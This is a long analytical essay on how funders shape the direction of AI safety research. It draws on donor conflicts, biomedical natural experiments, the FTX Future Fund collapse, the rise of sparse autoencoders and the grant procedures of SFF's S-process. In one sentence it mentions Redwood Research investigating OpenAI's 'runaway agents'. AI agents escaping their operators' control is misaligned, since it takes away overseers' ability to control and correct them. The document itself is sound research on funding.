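John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave the best-known insider explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024). He compares the field to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because it is too dark to look where he dropped them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The problems that decide whether advanced AI is safe are very hard, and work on them may produce nothing visible for years.
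2. Researchers need visible results, both to keep up their own morale and to impress employers, funders and newcomers.
3. People who work on easier problems therefore get more money and train more successors.
4. Solving the easier problems does not solve the hard ones.

If all this is true, the field can grow quickly but make little progress on what matters, even if nobody is dishonest or changes their mind. Suppose ten people work on hard problems and ten on easier ones. If the second group doubles every two years while the first only replaces those who leave, after six years ten people will work on the hard problems and 80 on the easier ones. The hard problems' share of researchers will have fallen from 50% to 11%. The conference record for theory looks very similar.

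One reply is that researchers who work on easier problems can find out sooner when they are wrong. Someone who builds a lie detector for today's models can find out next week that it doesn't work, whereas a theorist may spend five years on a definition that turns out to be useless. Two of the people interviewed in *Big Picture AI Safety* argued that the field should concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI will come from current methods, however likely that is, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist. This deliberately favours problems that researchers can study now, which is reasonable if current methods could lead to human-level AI.

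Daniel Filan, another interviewee, gave the best reason for doubt. He said that not long ago many people expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and that they now expect it to look like a language model. If researchers keep basing their expectations on the latest impressive system, studying current systems will always seem sensible but may always be slightly out of date.

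The other reply is that theoretical work has already been tried without clear success. MIRI began working on the risks in 2005 and later turned away from agent foundations. How much this should count against theory depends on how likely clear success was by now if the approach can work. Suppose someone was initially 50% confident that it can. If a workable approach had an 80% chance of clear success by now, the lack of success should lower that confidence to 17%. If the chance was only 20% because so few people were trying, confidence should fall only to 44%.

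The small chance seems closer to the truth for many theoretical ideas. Campos and Schiff give infra-Bayesianism (a mathematical theory of how agents should reason under deep uncertainty) and the Open Agency Architecture as examples of areas that at most a few dozen people pursue. They add that a funder can't find out whether such an area is promising without investing early. If so, a lack of results would reflect the lack of people as much as the quality of the idea.

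Wentworth's account of why researchers drift toward easier problems is plausible and fits the publication record. His claim that these are the wrong problems is a judgement about the technology, which can't be settled by interviews or paper counts. Someone who thinks future systems will resemble today's can accept the rest of his argument and still conclude that the field is working on the right problems.

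### A review of neglected work

The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to review gaps in AI safety work. He recommends talking to policymakers about extinction risk, writing legislation, training language models to take animals' interests into account, and planning for animal welfare after AI has transformed society.

He argues for political work on the grounds that research reduces risk only if governments or companies use it. He thinks far fewer people draft and promote laws than propose them. Research also takes a long time to produce benefits, and there may not be much time. He concludes that another advocate would do more good than another researcher.

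The evidence that advocacy is scarce is weak. The review's summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, cites quick estimates that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. In the main text, Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate the amounts. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe's count from LinkedIn profiles, which found three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group, so he had an interest in the result, though anyone can repeat his count.

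Dickens also admits that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why. Their view deserves fuller treatment, because if they are right, the shortage of advocates is a good thing. His research on protests found that peaceful ones increased public support, and he infers that milder advocacy probably doesn't backfire either. He calls this evidence indirect, and persuading the public is different from persuading a legislator.

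He argues that even if there is an 80% chance that AI aligned with human values will treat animals well, there is a 20% chance that it won't, and the subject gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. This shows that the problem could be large and that few people fund it, but not that money would reduce the 20% chance of a bad outcome.

The review barely covers which technical agendas lack support. Dickens left out technical research because he thought it was better funded, did not think he was well placed to judge it, and knew that several funders were already looking for neglected ideas there. He spent three months on the whole review and only an hour on some topics. He also takes effective altruist principles as given and expects his readers to agree with them, which shows that even a search for what the community has missed can start from its existing beliefs.

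### The dispute over donors from Anthropic

New money from Anthropic's founders and staff has made the argument about conformity much more concrete. Critics fear that these donors will give to people who share the company's theory of AI safety, which is to build powerful systems, study them closely, and solve the remaining technical problems in time. Groups that want to stop the development of such systems would then get little, and everyone else would learn which opinions attract funding.

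The personal ties are close. Transformer notes that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Early in 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. But 30 people is well under 1% of Anthropic's current staff, so these registrations are weak evidence of what the others believe.

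Karnofsky led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends that companies' safety claims be reviewed by independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. He has also written that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from employees who do.

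The same problem can arise with funders. As Stan points out, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, and the next round of that money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. A harsh report on an AI company could therefore, in principle, reduce the budget for the next one, though this isn't evidence that Redwood went easy on anyone.

Critics also see motivated reasoning in Karnofsky's preference for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. It may equally be his honest view of what companies will accept, and the fact that it suits him doesn't make it wrong. Well before this money was available, some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that campaigning for an unhelpful pause had been a mistake.

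The opposite view is that these donors are many, well informed and free to disagree. Thousands of people hold the shares. Some know from daily work which safety methods fail and which company promises mean little, and an outside foundation would struggle to learn as much. Individual donors also have more freedom in what they fund and no institution's reputation to protect, whereas Good Ventures, as a private foundation, can't fund political campaigns and faces tight limits on supporting lobbying.

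How independent AI company employees are as donors depends on how they choose projects. If each researched a few projects, they would add many separate judgements, but their jobs leave them little time and they may rely on the advisers who are ready to help. Their financial interests are harder to diversify than their judgements. Two employees may disagree about interpretability and theory, but both would lose money if a campaign to halt AI development succeeded. Selling their shares before donating would remove most of that conflict, but they would still have friends at the company and pride in its work.

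Grants made after the selling restrictions end will be better evidence than predictions. Relevant evidence will include whether any employees fund organisations that oppose Anthropic, and whether employees who share an adviser make the same gifts. If the company's critics get no grants, that alone won't prove they were punished, because some of their proposals may be weak. A fairer test would be to compare these decisions with how donors without AI shares treat the same proposals.

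Chen's questions for grantmakers show how quickly donors' views can spread before the donors have given much. He wrote the questions in October 2026 for a strategy summit, collected comments from about five people and published the result in November. Asked how exposed safety funding is to a crash, one respondent repeated a view heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but wasn't sure it was true. Another suggested asking AI systems to forecast the odds of an Anthropic crash. If every funder consulted the same model, they would share one more source of advice.

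Chen prints the comments anonymously, which may have made people franker but means readers can't check the commenters' interests. One commenter thought it would also be useful to work out what the new challenge would be if the companies crashed. Few grantmakers have a strong reason to raise this question with donors whose shares would lose value.

### What funders have openly asked for

Most of the evidence in these disputes is inference from friendships, shareholdings and who received what funding. Direct evidence of influence would be a funder asking for a different topic, a stated refusal, or a proposal that changed after a conversation with a donor.

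Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) lists 21 areas of technical safety research. Stars mark the funder's favourites, including work on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), and daggers mark topics for which the funder will set a high bar. Open Philanthropy asks applicants considering more than one area to avoid the topics marked with daggers and "ideally choose one of the starred topics".

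This instruction is a clear attempt to influence what people study, and it is aimed at those who are undecided, the group that matters for convergence. We can't tell whether it worked without knowing their earlier plans. A list of 21 areas also allows a fair amount of variety, and publishing preferences is kinder than letting people spend a month on a proposal that has little chance.

Good Ventures has also said that it no longer funds some kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds can suffer, or several organisations in the rationalist community, which grew up around MIRI and the forum LessWrong. These decisions show that a donor's preferences limit what its money can support, though they don't show what the affected people did next.

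Other refusals are harder to interpret. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. The lack of funding is evidence about the funder's choices, but the motive is her inference. The funder might think a pause is bad policy, doubt that protests work or want to avoid controversy. Campos and Schiff make the weaker claim that close ties with companies may limit the field's ability to fund work that seems too hostile to those companies, but they give no example of this happening.

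Funders attribute gaps to a shortage of staff. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending for a year or two. He said it had trouble hiring them. He added that when the team looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

His first claim has held up better than his second. After the technical team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and the funder's staff judged that their quality had stayed about the same. If they were right, there were plenty of good projects to find. But the staff were judging their own grants, and grantmakers tend to think well of projects they chose.

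### Who stays quiet

Researchers who depend on one funder have a reason not to criticise it, while applicants it has rejected have less to lose by doing so. Public testimony will therefore make funded researchers seem more content than they are, and the loudest complaints will come from people with grievances, even if neither group is lying.

Self-censorship in the choice of topic is even harder to see. A theorist who expects no funder to want her idea may write a proposal on evaluations instead, and after a year or two she may sincerely describe evaluations as her main interest. The FAR AI interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others, which is a good way to get interesting opinions but doesn't show how much the same people defer when they write a grant application.

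Disclosing interests helps readers a little. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of experts on research with human participants, states that all its researchers have experience of such research and that three also engage with technical AI safety, so readers can allow for a likely preference for those methods. Transformer discloses that its publisher has taken money from Longview as well as Coefficient Giving, and it still printed Elmore's accusation against its main funder. That counts in its favour, but disclosure doesn't show which articles an outlet decided not to write.

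An anonymous survey would produce more accurate answers, but in a field this small a job title and a research topic may be enough to identify someone. Randomised response offers better protection. Researchers are asked a question such as "Have you ever dropped a project because you thought a funder would dislike it?" Each one privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission.

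About half of all respondents will say "yes" because of the coin. If 62% say it, the extra 12 points come from the half who answered honestly, so the estimate is 0.12/0.5, or 24%. The coin protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise: with 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, compared with 6 points for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. A more useful survey would also ask what the project was, but then the coin would no longer protect respondents' privacy. To learn about the project, it would be better to interview people who have left the field and no longer need its grants, and to ask for the old drafts.

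## What happens when funding changes

Researchers' accounts of why they chose a topic are hard to check, so it helps to look at what they do when funding changes. Suppose a theorist switches to evaluations a month after a funder asks for them. The request may have caused the switch, or a new AI model may have prompted both. The clearest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a field's funding or leadership changes for reasons unrelated to the research. There are several in medical science and perhaps one in AI safety.

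### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get a biomedical scientist to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues targeted calls, each offering roughly $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched each call's topic, then looked at who applied. If scientists whose work is far from a topic apply only when the call offers a lot of money, the extra money is the price of getting them to change topic.

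In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an article about the study, Myers (2019) says that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, a change of a size common in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that having work in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile, and that the amount of money on offer mattered much less.

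The dollar figure is less certain than the general result. A draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) estimated that a change of one standard deviation would cost four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that even a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding". These figures come from a model of how scientists weigh money against effort, and a different model could give different ones.

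Myers also tested whether winning a targeted grant changed what scientists later published. As Myers explains in the online appendix, NIH panels review proposals by scientific subject, but the proposals then compete for the budgets of separate institutes, most of which cover a disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances because one institute has less money that year. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

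Congress influences the choice of topics, so the choice isn't random. A disease that worries Congress may attract scientists anyway, so the comparison between equally good proposals is better evidence than a count of papers before and after a funding call.

If AI safety works the same way, a call for proposals mostly finds people whose work is already close to the topic. The 2024 grants for benchmarks would then be better evidence of which benchmark builders Open Philanthropy found than of whether it got theorists to start building benchmarks. Open Philanthropy would still have changed the field, because only the people it funded could hire staff.

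### Longer grants and permission to fail

A funder can also change what people study without naming a topic. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) pays selected scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change course. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more definite plans. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, working paper 2009, published 2011) compared the two.

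Because HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, the study compared them with winners of five other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, according to Slate. The HHMI scientists, appointed between 1993 and 1995, went on to publish about 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more hits, meaning papers in the top 1% by citations. Their hit rate was therefore about 41% higher (1.96/1.39), so greater output alone doesn't explain the result. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before the appointment. More hits and more flops are what one would expect from people taking larger risks, and the topics of their papers also moved further from their earlier work.

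"The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News. That is a plausible explanation, but HHMI scientists also get prestige and substantial funding, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of tolerating early failure. It also can't rule out that HHMI's selectors spotted promise that selectors for the other awards missed. Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be real, and doubts that a scheme for a narrow elite would work for scientists in general.

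The study gives donors some reason to think that long grants would widen the range of AI safety research, though a weaker reason than it would in biology. A five-year grant protects a theorist from having to produce something publishable every year, but in a field where people expect dangerous systems within a few years, five years may be most of the time available. Long grants also wouldn't help if donors gave them only to people who had already succeeded at a popular agenda.

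### After a leading scientist dies

Factors other than funding also keep people out of a topic. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, 2019) studied what happened to the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. An algorithm grouped papers into subfields by their keywords, titles and abstracts, without using citations or co-authorship. For example, for a 1998 paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, the algorithm found 72 closely related papers, which formed one subfield.

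Azoulay and colleagues compared the resulting 3,076 subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. The two groups had followed the same trends until the deaths.

| Papers in the subfield, leaving out the star's own | Change after the death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
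| By everyone else, top 1% by citations | +38% |
| By everyone else, bottom 25% by citations | −3% (indistinguishable from zero) |

Co-authors originally wrote only about 11% of the papers, so their decline and the newcomers' growth nearly cancelled out. The total changed by about 5%, which could easily be chance, but the people doing the work and the ideas they drew on did change. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions using ideas from elsewhere, and the growth came almost entirely from papers that cited nothing else in the subfield.

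In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH funding panels and another three edited journals, so the records don't support the idea that stars used power over grants to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a star in the star's own subfield. The effect was smaller where the star's former co-authors held a large share of the subfield's NIH money (9%, against 19% where they held less), although the difference could be due to chance.

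For AI safety, this means a new donor may not be enough to bring outsiders into an agenda with a dominant figure. A field can also seem closed to outsiders even if no one has tried to exclude them.

The scientists who entered these subfields did not publish more in total, however, so they must have written fewer papers elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also don't call the stars a burden, and they suggest that gatekeeping may help a field in its early days by giving people shared assumptions and methods to build on. Parts of AI safety are young enough for that to apply, so the study does not clearly support breaking up the field's leading circles.

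### Fifteen funders with similar tastes

Adding funders may not spread money over more topics. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, examined nearly 20,000 grants from 15 major funders and found that the money went disproportionately to a small elite of researchers and a very narrow set of topics. They attribute this concentration to overlapping priorities, criteria that reward past excellence, and a lack of coordination between public and private funders.

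*Koncentration eller spredning*, a Danish report covering 2004 to 2016, counts 19,399 grants worth 52.9 billion kroner to 7,539 recipients, an average of about 7 million kroner each. But a fifth of Denmark's researchers received almost 90% of the money, according to Aagaard in *Time to break concentration*.

In doctoral work, Madsen extended the analysis to almost 120,000 grants from 22 Danish and British funders and concluded that similar priorities and criteria produced more concentration than any single funder might have intended. For example, suppose ten equally rich funders each give 30% of their money to a favourite topic and divide the rest equally among nine others. If every funder has a different favourite, each topic gets 10% of the total and the effective number of topics is 10. If they all have the same favourite, the effective number falls to 6.9. Each funder's own portfolio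 is equally varied in both cases, so none of them would notice a problem from its own records.

New private money doesn't necessarily reduce concentration. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* attributes part of the growing concentration of Danish research funding on certain people and topics to the growth of private funding. *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice*, which uses data on 65,000 British and Danish grants, links both concentrated funding and targeting by topic to less variety in what gets studied.

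These findings mostly describe where money went, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the studies of deaths and NIH calls. A topic may attract 15 funders because it is promising. Some of the figures are also out of date. LEO Foundation (2026), one of ten funders that paid for a newer analysis, reports about 18,000 grants worth more than 83 billion kroner for 2018 to 2024. The average grant was 4.6 million kroner, up from 2.7 million in the earlier period, though inflation and a different set of funders account for some of the rise. The new analysis covers only money that researchers could openly apply for, so a similar one for AI safety would leave out most of what Coefficient Giving does.

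### The malaria chief's complaint

Medicine's closest parallel to AI safety may be malaria research after the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began funding it. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) puts the foundation's spending on malaria research at about $1.2 billion since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. The average in the 1990s was $84 million a year.

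*Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) describes a memo in which Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the foundation's influence on malaria research. Kochi called the foundation's money crucial, but wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding tied to that of others in the group. He argued that independent reviews of the evidence had become hard to get because each scientist had an interest in protecting the others' work. He also feared that the foundation would take over the WHO's role in making policy.

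The foundation rejected the argument, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* Kochi was not a neutral judge either. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that the dispute might be a turf war with an undiplomatic official whose agency was losing influence, but added that he could still be right. Kochi later lost the malaria post. In a report carried by Global Policy Forum, a WHO spokesman said that his absence was unrelated to his comments.

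Part of his complaint follows from arithmetic alone. If one funder supports 70% of the people qualified to review a piece of work, the chance that three randomly chosen reviewers are all independent of that funder is 0.3³, or less than 3%, even without a cartel. The memo offered only an insider's impression of whether the reviewers then go easy on each other. A proper test would compare reviews of the same work by people with and without Gates money.

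Kochi's other claim, that scientists had begun to think alike, is harder to judge because malaria research grew so much. When a donor doubles the size of a field, dissenters may account for a much smaller share of the field's discussion even if their funding hasn't changed.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is the best natural experiment AI safety has had on the effects of losing funding. Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the fund in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. The fund reported that it had committed about $130 million by the end of June. Its staff resigned on 10 November, and Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange filed for bankruptcy the next day. The exchange failed for reasons unrelated to AI safety research, so the loss of funding did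 not reflect the quality of that research.

Evidence from medical research suggests what to expect when funding stops abruptly. Tham (2020) studied NIH laboratories whose grants lapsed while they waited for renewal. Over the two years around the gap, the laboratories cut their spending by more than 20% in an average month, and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cuts were to total staff pay. Laboratories with other grants cut less, but many of the Future Fund's grantees were individuals or new groups with no other grant.

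The publication record shows no sign of a collapse. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and brought the field more attention than it had ever had. A comparison of 2022 with 2023 therefore measures the combined effect of both events.

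The collapse also changed how other funders behaved. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for long-term causes while it reconsidered how good a project had to be to receive funding, but it invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money. Its technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell by 30% between 2022 and 2023. The field therefore lost some money from both funders, though some grantees moved from one to the other. The bankruptcy estate also asked recipients to return money, so even grantees who had been paid in full could lose it, and cautious organisations left theirs unspent.

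The Future Fund had also given about a hundred people budgets to grant as they saw fit. The loss of these grantmakers may have affected the variety of research more than the loss of money did. A grantee who moved from one of them to Open Philanthropy had replaced the money, but had to satisfy a different funder with its own views on which agendas were promising.

A better comparison would use the timing of payments. Some Future Fund grantees had received their money by early November, and others with equally firm promises had not. The order of payment probably depended more on paperwork than on research agendas, though the fund may have paid its favourites sooner. An analyst could follow both groups for three years and record who left the field, who joined a company and who changed topic. If unpaid theorists moved to popular agendas more often than paid ones, the loss of money was probably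 the cause. The paid grantees' risk of having to repay would make the two groups more alike, so the comparison would, if anything, understate the effect.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including digital minds and parts of the rationalist community. Because the withdrawal was deliberate, it is a worse natural experiment than an unplanned loss of funding would be. Moskovitz publicly attributed the decision more to his energy and reputation than to a shortage of money. When a donor leaves an area because it is controversial or tiring to defend, other donors may avoid the remaining projects for the same reasons.

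Other funders filled some of the gaps. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund jointly offered fellowships and grants for work on digital sentience. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, asked the public for $3 million in late 2024 and raised much of it from the forum's readers and donors who already had ties to Lightcone.

Research on digital minds thus seems to have grown after its most important donor, Good Ventures, withdrew. That doesn't show that the donor was irrelevant, since the research might have grown faster with its money. Chatbots were also becoming more lifelike at the time, and Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI models in 2024 and announced a research programme on it the following spring.

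The withdrawal itself may also have brought in new donors, because their gifts no longer risked displacing Good Ventures' money. If so, other donors should have moved faster into the areas that Good Ventures announced it was leaving than into similar areas where its grants had shrunk without an announcement. Testing this would require a list of what Good Ventures stopped funding and when, and only part of that is public.

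Groups that replace lost funding are easier to see than groups that don't, so counting only the successes would make every funder's withdrawal look harmless. Lightcone could appeal to the readers of its own website, an option that a three-person group without an audience would not have. If such a group closed, its last grant may be the only record its staff left.

### The rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoders

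Researchers sometimes change research direction when funders have done very little. Between 2023 and 2025, a large share of interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders, and some of them later moved away from them.

The method addresses a basic difficulty. A single artificial neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and legal citations, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a much longer list, called features. If x is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one point, the autoencoder calculates

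f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, f says how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. W, V, b and c are learned by making this quantity as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. With luck, each feature then stands for one thing that a person can name.

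In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used sparse autoencoders to split 512 neurons of a tiny model into more than 4,000 features, many of which made sense to people. In May 2024, the company found millions of features in one of its commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 the next month, and over the summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 trained autoencoders for anyone to use.

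In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe, a much simpler method, did better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar settings. The team said it would give this line of work lower priority, but research continued. That same week, Anthropic published detailed traces of a model's reasoning that relied on a closely related method, and DeepMind released another large set of autoencoders that December.

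The timing fits published results much better than it fits grants. Researchers began rushing to the method in late 2023, when Open Philanthropy's technical grants outside evaluations were falling. Some of them moved away in 2025, even though its technical grants more than tripled that year.

Grants may still have helped indirectly, since philanthropists pay for training programmes where many newcomers learned the method, some of them from DeepMind staff. Company money mattered too, because training autoencoders on a large model is expensive and the free ones spared students that expense. A result that changes what people work on isn't necessarily good evidence. The first papers came from famous teams and had striking pictures, while the practical test that disappointed DeepMind came a year and a half later. Researchers may have followed the leading teams both when they took up the method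 and when they dropped it.

One could distinguish teams that responded to evidence from those that imitated others by checking when each team decided to drop the method and what results it had seen by then. Teams that ran their own tests and dropped the method before March 2025 were responding to evidence. A team that had good results of its own but dropped the method a week after DeepMind's announcement was probably following DeepMind. An index of agendas would not show these changes, because a researcher who switches from autoencoders to linear probes is still doing interpretability.

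### What carries over from biomedicine

Getting researchers to switch topics probably takes less money in AI safety than in medicine. Myers's scientists had spent years learning one specialty, and many had laboratories equipped for it. A young safety researcher with some rented computing power can start on a new agenda in months. A $100,000 grant might therefore be enough to prompt a switch that takes millions at the NIH, and funders would have more influence over topics than you would expect from his figures. The medical figures may be a better guide for a mathematician who has spent ten years on theory.

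Funding calls tend to attract people who already work on related topics. This should also hold in AI safety, because it depends on people's ordinary preferences and not on laboratory equipment. The Danish lesson about funders with similar tastes should apply too, perhaps more strongly, because AI safety's funders share advisers and sometimes money.

The NIH has no counterpart to the large AI companies. Suppose a manager at one of them moves 20 people to another agenda, and philanthropists then fund the agenda the company left. Some of the same people may resign and apply for that money, which would look like a funder changing researchers' minds when the company had already done so. Companies also control access to the newest models. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it are likely to favour insiders. The departure of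 a leading safety researcher might therefore do less to let outsiders in than the death of a leading biologist did.

AI safety has too few agendas and funders for comparisons between them to give a reliable estimate of what funding changes do. It has about 70 agendas, a handful of large funders and one bankruptcy, whereas the study of deaths covered 452 star scientists and more than 34,000 subfields. Natural experiments in AI safety can suggest explanations, but estimating effects will require data on individual applicants.

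### A study at the cut-off

A funder that scores its applications could provide those data. Suppose it funds every proposal that scores 7 or more out of 10. Applicants who scored 7.1 and 6.9 are probably much alike, and the difference in their scores may be due to chance, such as a reviewer being tired. If their later research differs, the grant is the likely reason.

Before applying, each researcher would list their current projects and what they would do without the grant. Two or three years later, the analyst would collect everything they had produced, including blog posts and code, and measure how close it was to the topic of the call. With y for that closeness, s for the score, and D equal to 1 for proposals above the line and 0 for those below, the analyst would fit

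y = a + tD + b(s − 7) + cD(s − 7)

to applicants near the line. The terms in b and c allow for better proposals leading to different work anyway. The jump at the line is t, and that is the estimated effect of being above it.

Getting enough applicants would be hard. The table gives the smallest jump in y, in standard deviations, that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting if scores are evenly spread.

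| Applicants near the line, on each side | Smallest jump the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.56 |
| 700 | 0.30 |

A jump of 1.25 would mean the grant had transformed people's research. The Alignment Project has funded about 60 projects, so a study of a single round from a fund that size could detect only enormous effects. To detect smaller ones, several funders would have to pool their scores over several years. A lottery among the proposals near the line would need only a quarter as many people, because chance would make the two groups alike and the analyst would not have to estimate the slopes.

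Refused applicants may also find money elsewhere. If 90% of applicants just above the line and 40% of those just below it get funding from any source, crossing the line raises the chance of funding by only 50 percentage points. The effect of being funded is then t/0.5, twice the measured jump, and correspondingly harder to estimate. A funder has little power over what the field studies if nearly everyone it refuses gets the same project funded elsewhere, but if hardly anyone does, its reviewers are in practice deciding for the whole field.

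Funders would have to check for inflated scores, since a grantmaker who likes a proposal scored at 6.9 may be tempted to raise it to 7.0. An unusually large number of proposals at exactly 7.0 would suggest this had happened. Coefficient Giving could include only its open calls, because no cutoff score separates the grantees its staff find themselves from the people they never contacted. The results would also apply only to borderline applicants, so they would not show how a $160 million grant affects an organisation that one funder has already decided to back.

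The study would also miss any influence that funders have before anybody applies. Applicants who changed their topic to please the funder may keep the new one whether they win or lose, and the analyst would then find no jump. A small experiment could measure this influence. An independent team would first ask 400 researchers, in confidence, for their plans. The funder would then send them all the same call for proposals, but with one set of topics marked as favoured for a randomly chosen half and a different set for the rest. Both sets would have to be topics that the funder wanted to fund. If the two halves proposed the same things, the funder's preferences had not changed what researchers asked to do.

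## Procedures funders use to spread money and avoid duplication

Funders can change how they work without waiting for such an experiment. Several procedures already in use might spread money more widely or stop donors from paying for the same thing twice. Most of the evidence on how well these procedures work comes from the people who ran them or took part.

### The S-process

A donor who gives money to a foundation gets that foundation's judgement on every grant. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with an arrangement in which several recommenders each describe what they would do with any given budget, then compete to convince the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works this way. Its page on *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the S stands for "simulation", because software simulates the grants that would follow from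 different choices. The process has five main steps:

1. The funders agree on six recommenders, who look through the applications.
2. For each project they assess, the recommenders draw a curve showing how much value each further dollar would have. The curve normally falls as the grant grows, because the most useful work gets funded first.
3. The software gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, it spends a little money on whatever that recommender values most, given what the others have already funded.
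4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
5. The funders decide how much money to put behind each recommender, and the software recalculates the grants. The funders have the final say.

Suppose two recommenders, Grace and Henry, take turns allocating $100,000 at a time from a total of $600,000. The table shows how much they value each additional $100,000 for three projects.

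| Recommender and project | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace: interpretability | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Grace: evaluations | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Grace: theory | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Henry: interpretability | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Henry: evaluations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Henry: theory | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Grace goes first and gives $100,000 to interpretability. Henry would have done the same, but he values a second $100,000 there at only 3, so he funds theory. In the next two rounds, Grace funds interpretability again and then evaluations, while Henry funds theory both times. Interpretability ends up with $200,000, evaluations with $100,000 and theory with $300,000. If the software had averaged their values instead, theory would have received $200,000 at most.

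If the donor trusts Grace twice as much as Henry, she gets two turns for each of his, and all three projects receive $200,000.

A project therefore needs only one enthusiastic recommender. This helps unusual ideas, but a harmful project can also get money when five of the six recommenders dislike it, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

The process also rewards some dishonesty. If Henry goes first and answers honestly, he pays for interpretability himself and theory gets only $200,000. If he pretends to dislike interpretability, Grace pays for it and theory gets $300,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, acknowledges in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but says that others would notice.

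Having six recommenders does not guarantee a range of opinions. In the 2021 round, most of the $9.6 million went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although SFF has no formal tie to the movement. The smaller grants are more varied. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes Jaan Tallinn's giving as ranging from a campaign for the legal rights of rivers to research on longevity, with most of the money going to work on superintelligent AI.

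### Thirty hours for 200 applications

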